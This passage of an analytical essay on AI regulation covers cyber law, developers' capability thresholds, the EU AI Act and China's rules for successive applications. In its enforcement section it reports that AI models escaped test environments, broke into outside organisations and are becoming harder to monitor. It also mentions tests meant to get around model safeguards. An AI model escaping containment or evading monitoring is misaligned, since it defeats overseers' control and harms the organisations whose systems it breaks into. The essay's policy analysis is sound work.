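Computer-crime law covers the harm most clearly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 both prohibit unauthorised access to computers. They apply whether the intruder guesses a password, buys a hacking tool or directs an AI agent, so legislators did not have to amend them for language models. This is an advantage of rules about uses. But prosecutors can act only after the attack, and only if they can identify and reach the attacker. The Illinois biometric act had the same weakness with Clearview, although a court can at least order a company to stop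 selling a database, while no order can undo the theft of secret information.

The British act also covers someone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used for such a crime. A seller of hacking software is more likely to meet that test than the maker of a general assistant. Export controls have a similar limit. Since 2013 the Wassenaar countries have controlled software "specially designed" to create or deliver certain kinds of intrusion software, and a general-purpose model is not specially designed to do either.

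### Developers' own thresholds

EU law puts duties concerning cyber risk on the makers of the most capable models, but the first limits on release came from the developers. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, in December 2023. Under the current version, as OpenAI explains, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

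1. it can find unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help;
2. it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical. AISI later said the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly under the second criterion. That judgement depends on how hardened Zero Energy was.

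The threshold led to a delay and stronger safeguards, but it did not keep the models off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try again, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk. According to Thesis9, a more permissive version is available only to approved security users.

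Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview was less formal. The 2024 version of its scaling policy, the company's equivalent of OpenAI's framework, listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill with exploits as one of the main reasons for the decision.

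These rules applied to the model itself. Unlike any list of uses, they took effect before release and did not depend on what the model was for. Their weakness is that the developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what follows. The developer also chooses which defenders get access. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that in spring 2026 the US National Security Agency could use Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, could not.

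### Attacks and defences in late 2026

One company's threshold also does not restrict other companies' models. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency largely blamed freely available attack software, much of it built for authorised security testing, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Holding back the strongest models did not prevent these attacks, though it may have prevented worse ones.

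The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. An AI agent can find in minutes an exposed access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future tools may be designed for stealth. This supports the view that society can deal with much of the harm by protecting its computers, whatever rules it applies to models.

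Defenders also benefit from this ability. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* by Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. As of early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way to find faults before release.

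The short run looks worse for defenders. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it, and the thousands of unpatched faults that Anthropic had found by April show how far repair can fall behind discovery. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more at first because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Drew Breunig argues that if models keep finding exploits for as long as someone pays for more tokens, defenders will have to outspend attackers on looking for them (cited in Willison, 2026).

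The NCSC's reassurance about good practice applied to the attacks it had seen by November, which mostly involved cheaper models and known weaknesses. Zero Energy followed many of the agency's recommended practices, and two models still got through it, although they had a head start and nobody was watching. On the day AISI published the result, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

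## The EU AI Act

The European Union's duties on cyber risk come from the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a final text. The Act gained a chapter on general-purpose models during these negotiations.

### The 2021 proposal

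The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) defined AI partly by method. An AI system was software made with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed three groups:

1. machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning;
2. approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules that people have written;
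3. statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

This list would have stayed applicable for longer than the American export control of 2020 because it was much broader. A company that replaced a convolutional network with a Transformer would still have been using machine learning, and the Commission could have added new techniques without new legislation. But the third group could have included a spreadsheet that fits a line through last year's sales.

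This broad definition was tolerable because few duties applied to a system merely for being AI. Most depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider supplied it for. The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to regulate "high-risk" uses closely. Some high-risk uses were safety functions in products that already needed outside approval, such as lifts and medical devices. The rest fell into eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and the courts. AT&T's cheque reader would have counted as AI but not as high-risk.

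The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 almost a year earlier. In an introductory passage, the Commission wrote only that suppliers of pre-trained models and other components should cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that used them. Because GPT-3 had no specific intended purpose, OpenAI would have had very few obligations. A company that turned GPT-3 into an essay marker for schools would have had to meet the full requirements, including providing evidence about a model it had not built and could not inspect.

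### Drafts before and after ChatGPT

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. However, the Council had already been debating general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Date | Draft | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
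| November 2021 | Council, Slovenian presidency | Outside the law until someone gives it a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | Council, French presidency | Some high-risk requirements if people may use it for high-risk purposes |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | The same principle, with details left to the Commission |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for all "foundation models", whatever their use |
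| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most capable |

The Slovenian draft put all the responsibility on whoever chose the regulated purpose. The French draft moved some of it to the original developer, who knew more about the system and was often the only one able to change it. The Council kept that principle in December 2022 but exempted developers who in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

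The drafts therefore included duties for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but these applied only to systems that could be put to a high-risk use. Provisions that regulated a model for its own capabilities, regardless of how it was used, entered the drafts after the release.

Three weeks before ChatGPT's release, *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) argued that the Council's approach would not work. A developer can improve a language model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased when one customer uses it to grade essays and another to search legal documents. Engler wanted developers who sold models for high-risk uses to give customers the model itself, along with information about its data and training. The customers could then test it properly and take full responsibility for the result.

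This would have suited a law scoped by use and made a legal definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary. But companies that charge for access to a model have strong commercial reasons to keep its weights private. Engler also conceded that the proposal would do nothing about people who use models to make fake pornography or disinformation, and would probably make those problems slightly worse by spreading the models more widely.

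Parliament took the opposite approach and put duties on the developer regardless of use. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a guide to legal definitions of AI published by Aspen Digital, say it wanted to require a series of public disclosures for all foundation models. They say the Council wanted self-regulation through a code of conduct, because it feared that regulation would hinder innovation, especially among emerging European firms. This was a retreat from the Council's 2022 position. France, Germany and Italy had pushed for self-regulation in a joint paper in November 2023, when Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were promising model developers.

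The Commission suggested tiers, with heavier duties for models with "high impact capabilities", and the negotiators agreed on a version of this. The final text included legal duties for every general-purpose model, as Parliament wanted. It also included the code of practice that the governments wanted, but as a way to comply with the law rather than a substitute for it. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

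### High-risk uses in the final Act

The negotiators dropped the annex listing AI techniques. The final Act defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. This wording is close to an OECD definition.

The two routes to high-risk status remained, one through regulated products and the other through the eight areas. A system on the list can be exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task such as sorting documents by type. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data.

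Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy and security. They must check that they have met these requirements before the system goes on sale or into use.

The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight areas, and only if they pose at least as much risk as uses already listed. This lets it update the list to cover new applications of familiar kinds. For example, it could add a new kind of software for managing workers. It could not add coding assistants on the grounds that they are useful to attackers, because programming is not one of the eight areas. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add them, which is slow.

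### General-purpose models in the final Act

The negotiators defined a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is hard to apply because someone has to decide how many tasks make a "wide range" and how well a model must do them. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models began, the Commission published guidelines with a simpler test: a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with a billion weights passes 10^23 after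 about 17 trillion tokens.

The requirement about outputs excludes game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which a threshold of 10^23 operations alone would have covered. Lenhart and colleagues note that the Commission also excludes models that only transcribe speech or sharpen images, however much computation their training took. The criteria are indicative, and a smaller model can still count if it is unusually general. The Commission can revise guidelines far more easily than Parliament and the Council can revise the Act, but Lenhart and colleagues doubt that the Commission will keep up with the leading companies. They also note that "competently" is never defined in the guidelines.

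Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from especially strong capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion weights would pass that threshold after training on the same 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3's training took about a thirtieth of that amount. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold,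 which matters because critics doubt that compute tracks risk.

Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Much of this resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but a signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

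OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only official technical standards can do that, and the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose an American company sells access to a chatbot built on its own model, which took more than 10^25 operations to train. A Dutch retailer connects the chatbot to its recruitment inbox and fine-tunes it on past applications. The chatbot scores each applicant out of 100, and recruiters see only the 50 applicants with the highest scores.

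Software for filtering job applications is on the high-risk list, and the exception for minor tasks does not cover the retailer's system because it profiles applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk counts as its provider. The retailer therefore has the duties of both a provider and a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work.

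| Company | Reason | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Supplies a general-purpose model | Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy, summary of training data | August 2025 |
| American developer | Its model exceeds 10^25 operations | Testing, systemic-risk measures, incident reports, security | August 2025 |
| American developer | Supplied the chatbot that the retailer changed | Help for the retailer, unless it had ruled out high-risk changes | December 2027 |
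| Retailer | Gave the chatbot a high-risk purpose | Risk management, documentation, accuracy, oversight, a check before use, registration | December 2027 |
| Retailer | Uses the system on applicants | Trained staff to oversee it, logs, notice to applicants | December 2027 |

Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the first two sets of duties, under the transitional rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

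The retailer does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 50,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of that limit. The reinforcement learning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT would also have been well below the limit.

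The retailer must do most of the work with the least information. It must show that the system is accurate and does not discriminate, but it cannot examine the text the developer used to train the model. In July 2026, legislators amended Article 25 to make the developer's obligations more specific. The original provider must now share enough documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and give it technical access for testing. This is a weaker version of what Engler proposed in 2022. The amendments also added fines for failing to cooperate.

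A developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. If the retailer did so anyway, it would break the developer's terms and have to meet its own legal duties without help. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, with no such opt-out. It is unclear how the two paragraphs fit together.

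A manager who pastes forty CVs into an ordinary chat assistant is a harder case, because nobody has built or adapted anything. Lenhart and colleagues describe a similar example from Boine and Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher uses a language model to evaluate students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must produce the required documentation. A literal reading would impose a provider's duties on someone who only typed a question, while a lenient reading would let employers avoid those duties by using a chat assistant instead of building a dedicated tool. European discrimination and data-protection law applies to the manager in either case.

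### Inferring emotions at work

The Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the Council's final vote, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images. During the demonstration, a researcher turned on a phone camera and asked the model to guess his emotional state, and it did. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for regulating companies by their research spending, asked in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces.

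OpenAI probably did not break the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace by releasing GPT-4o. The ban covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", and OpenAI offered GPT-4o for almost any purpose. The ban also covers use, so a call-centre manager who points a camera at staff and has the model report who looks angry would break it, although the same manager could lawfully use the model to draft a rota. Asking the model to judge the mood of an email would also be legal, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

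Ball objected that people may lawfully guess each other's emotions, so a machine should be allowed to do the same. He argued that lawmakers should prohibit harmful conduct, whatever tool is used, instead of trying to anticipate every use of a general technology. Sam Hammond, whose work Ball was criticising, agreed that the EU's approach was far too broad, but argued that this was a reason to single out leading developers by compute.

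Ball's comparison overlooks scale and power. Software can score every employee all day, which no supervisor could do, and an employee is in a poor position to object. The Act gives this imbalance as a reason for the ban, along with doubts about whether such systems work reliably. The ban still leaves the capability available to people who benefit from it, such as a blind person who wants to know whether a friend is smiling.

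The ban is weaker on enforcement. There is no separate emotion-recognition product to take off the market, so an authority would have to find out what individual managers ask a general assistant, and the ban does not clearly require OpenAI to stop them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dealt with this problem differently. It added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The law gives training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse as examples of safeguards.

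The new ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, targets a harmful use and puts a duty on the maker of any general system that could easily be used for it, without forbidding the capability itself. This works fairly well for images because a filter can often recognise a forbidden one. The maker of a chat assistant would find it harder to tell whether a photographed face belongs to a friend or an employee.

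### The 2026 amendments

The rules on high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changing the Act, and the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules now apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The European Union legislators' official reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than expected. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

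Systems already in use get further relief. If the retailer starts using its screening system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the system's design. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems have not changed. This exemption suits products that rarely change, such as lifts, better than chatbots, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, but the amendments do not settle this.

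The Commission proposed the rules on uses in 2021, and they will take effect more than six and a half years later. The chapter on models, which legislators added last, has applied since August 2025. A likely reason is that a few dozen large developers could work from a single code of practice, while the rules on uses need standards and inspectors for areas as different as exam marking and border control. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether rules on uses are well designed, but it shows that they can take a lot of preparation.

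The amendments also brought back a list of techniques, but for a minor purpose. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside body, and a new annex classifies these bodies by the technology they are competent to assess. Its categories include expert systems, machine learning on images, generative AI, and "emerging" technologies such as AI agents. The Commission can update the categories, and a mistake in them would not remove any system from the Act's scope.

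The amendments gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The Office would supervise the American company's chatbot, while a Dutch authority would supervise the retailer's screening system.

### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

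Its first known cases concern events from that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

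According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

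Any case has to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives that view some support, because the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it does not easily describe an agent that escaped.

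The model involved complicates OpenAI's case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes the company's technical report as saying that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't cover models they never release. An introductory passage of the Act partly supports this, excusing a provider's own model from the duties only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might be essential to those products, and one that breaks into a European company's computers might affect those rights. This may be one reason the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

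The exemption made sense for the Commission's 2021 proposal. Software that marks essays cannot treat a pupil unfairly until a school uses it, so there was little need to regulate it in the laboratory. But an agent that can attack computers may do harm during testing, before its developer has decided whether to sell it. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties would begin too late for some of the risks that its chapter on models was meant to cover.

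Even where the duties clearly apply, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers against the two companies if necessary, from evaluating their models itself to fining them and taking the models off the market.

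## China's rules for successive applications

The EU's rules on high-risk uses will take effect more than six years after the Commission proposed them. Supporters of rules about applications can reply that officials need little foresight if they can write a new rule soon after each new application appears. China comes closest to testing this idea, with five such rules taking effect between March 2022 and July 2026.

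*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) calls China's approach "vertical and iterative". Each rule covers one group of related applications, and when a rule proves inadequate, regulators issue another. This resembles Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct later. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an agency founded to control online content, has led the rulemaking.

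### What prompted each rule

| Application | Issued | In force | What prompted the rule | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | The news app Toutiao; food-delivery apps | Let users switch off recommendations; promote approved content; protect couriers' pay and rest |
| Synthetic media | November 2022 | January 2023 | Face-swapping videos and the app Zao | Label generated content; verify users' identities |
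| Generative AI services | July 2023 | August 2023 | ChatGPT | Use lawful training data; work to improve accuracy and prevent discrimination |
| Labelling of AI content | March 2025 | September 2025 | Image and text generators in general | Label content according to a national standard |
| Human-like companions | April 2026 | July 2026 | Companion apps; American lawsuits over suicides | Limit dependence; respond to crises; offer no virtual partners to minors |

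*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the first rule back to December 2016, when the founder of Toutiao's parent company, ByteDance, told a magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that choice to an algorithm. Regulators later added a provision on workers' rights, after a September 2020 magazine article caused a public outcry by describing how delivery apps set times so short that riders ran red lights.

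The second rule began as a response to deepfakes, realistic fake images or sound made with AI. In February 2019 a video with one actress's face swapped for another's spread across the Chinese internet, and that August the app Zao let anyone make something similar. Tencent, a technology company with plans for AI-generated media, then published a report arguing for the more neutral term "deep synthesis". Regulators adopted the term and a much wider scope that included text. The wider scope may have been partly an unintended result of lobbying, but it meant that the rule covered chatbots before ChatGPT existed.

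How quickly China regulated these applications depends on whether one counts from the draft rule or from an earlier public event. The recommendation rule took effect about six months after its first draft but more than five years after the Toutiao interview. The synthetic-media rule took effect nearly a year after its draft and almost four years after the face-swap video. Only the generative-AI rule was quick by both measures, taking effect four months after its draft and eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

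Regulators acted in the meantime. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Two months after Zao appeared, it issued a short rule requiring labels on fake video. China's fast revision of its rules has therefore included a good deal of improvisation under general powers over the internet.

### The algorithm registry

The later rules came faster partly because regulators could reuse what they had already built, most importantly the algorithm registry. Under the first rule, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a company must file with the registry within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its area of use and the company's assessment of its own security.

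The rule lists five types of algorithm, including those that personalise recommendations, filter searches, assign work and generate content. These types are defined by function rather than method, but the rule applies to individual algorithms, which makes it laborious to comply with. Sheehan reports that some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app.

| Duty | Recommendation rule | Synthetic-media rule | Generative-AI rule | Companion rule |
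|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Created the registry | Added firms that supply the technology | Same procedure | Companies may need to update their filing |
| Security assessment | Services that could influence public opinion | The same, plus tools that edit faces or voices | Same trigger as the first rule | New triggers, including launch and number of users |
| Labels | Mark generated content found without a label | Visible labels and hidden marks | Refers back to the synthetic-media rule | Also remind users that they are talking to AI |
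| Training data | No specific duty | Security and personal information | Lawful sources, better quality, rules for human labellers | Separate consent for sensitive data from chats |

The filing and assessment requirements carried over with small changes. Regulators had to write most of the duties on training data from scratch, because such duties had mattered little for news feeds. The protections against emotional dependence were also largely new, although the first rule already barred companies from designing algorithms that lead users into addiction.

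The registry's function has also changed more than its legal text. Under the first rule, the CAC must accept a complete filing within 30 working days, so registration should be little more than paperwork. But according to Sheehan, when chatbots arrived in 2023, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. A draft standard that October set out tests for developers to pass before registering. No training dataset could contain 4% or more objectionable material, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many such prompts a model could refuse.

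In practice, China has added a pre-release inspection of models to its rules about applications. The tests mainly concern political and social content, so they would be a poor guide to whether a model can break into computers. But they show that a regulator can turn a disclosure requirement into something like a licence without new legislation. This is convenient for the regulator but makes it harder for companies to work out what the law requires.

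### One app under three rules

Suppose a company launches a phone app in February 2023 that swaps faces in photographs and answers questions in writing. The recommendation rule already applies, because it covers algorithms that generate content. The synthetic-media rule also applies, because its definition lists both face swapping and "question-and-answer dialogues" (AGORA's archived translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). The company must label the output, verify users' identities and prompt users to get consent from the people whose faces they edit.

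These duties work well for the face swaps, because viewers can learn from a label that a scene never happened, which is what they most need to know. The duties work poorly for the written answers, because a user who is given the wrong dose of a medicine can't tell from an "AI-generated" label that the dose is wrong. The synthetic-media rule bans fake news but doesn't generally require answers to be accurate, and its training-data duties mostly concern security and personal information. It also covers only services provided over the internet, so it doesn't apply to a program that runs entirely on the user's own computer.

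ChatGPT came out five days after regulators signed this rule, and the CAC soon decided that the rule was inadequate. Regulators had drafted it with deepfakes in mind, so although its definition included most of the new products, it imposed the wrong duties on them.

The CAC's April 2023 draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could meet. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that regulators also removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and explicitly excluded services not offered to the public.

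Even then the two rules were not fully consistent. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires labels on content "such as images and video" under the synthetic-media rule. It does not mention text there, although the earlier rule requires labels on some chatbot answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is devoted to labelling and cites all three earlier rules as its basis. Regulators published the technical standard in time for it to take effect on the same day as the 2025 rule, whereas the tests for generative AI had come months after the rule they supported.

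The company with the imaginary app would therefore have had to adapt to new duties in August 2023 and again in September 2025, even though its product had not changed. Revising the rules creates this burden, but a company waiting for a single comprehensive law would have had no clear rules during those years.

### Companion chatbots

The CAC published its draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI in December 2025. No Chinese case had attracted as much attention as the American lawsuit against Character.ai, in which a mother alleged that a chatbot had encouraged her son's suicidal thoughts. Chinese policy discussions often cited the lawsuit, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Regulators can show modest foresight by learning from harm in other countries before it becomes prominent in their own. AI companions were already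 popular in China. An industry estimate cited by Just Security put the companion market at 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in 2025.

The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and "engages in emotional interaction", which could describe nearly any chatbot. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed a narrower test based on behaviour. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions:

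1. the system is actively recognising the user's emotions;
2. the results affect its answers;
3. it uses a structured empathetic style.

Under this test, a general assistant could come under the rule during one conversation and not during another.

The final rule is simpler. It applies only to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, not to those without it, such as customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to AI, and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If a user's life seems to be in danger, they must contact a guardian or emergency contact. They also need a safety assessment before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly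 active users.

As with generative AI, regulators loosened the draft's data rules. The draft required separate consent before a company trained models on any conversation with a user. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* had identified this as a requirement companies would probably resist, because they could previously use such data by default as long as users could find the opt-out within four clicks. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

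On 15 July 2026, the day the rule took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew features that let people create and talk to their own characters. People had also used these features for language practice and writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), so the withdrawal went further than the rule's aim. The rule may not have been the only reason. ByteDance called the withdrawal a product adjustment, and an industry observer suggested that the features made little money, according to Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026). Some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026).

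Companies can quickly remove a feature for building characters, but the underlying language model can presumably still play a character if a user asks it to. It is also unclear whether a work assistant becomes a companion when a lonely user confides in it every evening. Chat assistants pose the same problem for medical-device law, and China's next rule, a proposal on AI-generated virtual people, may raise it too. *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026) discusses the proposal, which appeared while the companion rule was still new.

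### Can revision replace foresight?

The Chinese record supports the argument for fast revision in one important respect. The CAC did not have to predict ChatGPT to regulate it within nine months of its release. Officials also learned from each round of rulemaking. When they first met companies to discuss the registry, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and the companies had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. By 2025 officials could coordinate a rule and a detailed standard.

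There is much less evidence about whether the rules achieved their aims. The delivery company Meituan said in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of each delivery time and uses the longest, which suggests that the article on workers had some effect. But Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that couriers' conditions remained gruelling. Many provisions also help the party control information, and the rules protect people from companies far better than from the state.

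Revision also depends on regulators noticing a problem. Millions of people used Toutiao, Zao and the delivery apps, and the CAC, which monitors online discussion, was very unlikely to miss the complaints. Research and internal use are less visible, and the generative-AI rule excludes both unless the company offers a service to the public. The rule would not cover a Chinese counterpart to the OpenAI research model that escaped its test environment, or an employer that screens CVs with an in-house model, although data-protection law would still apply to the employer.

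China has started to regulate AI research before it leads to a product. In March 2026 several agencies issued measures on ethics review, which, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, apply to AI research and technical development that may pose ethical risks. Organisations must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must review some high-risk work, but the measures rely heavily on committees that oversee their own organisations.

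The speed would be hard to copy elsewhere. The CAC can draft a rule, consult experts and other ministries, and issue it without a vote in the legislature. Its formal penalties are small. The maximum fine under the companion rule is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is too little to deter ByteDance. Companies comply because officials can suspend a service, order app stores to remove it or summon an executive. A government that had to win each dispute in court would get much slower results from the same rules.

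Even with these powers, regulators revise the rules after the first harm has occurred. That was tolerable for news feeds and couriers' timetables, which companies could change the next day, but it would not be tolerable for an attack on a power grid.

### Plans for a general AI law

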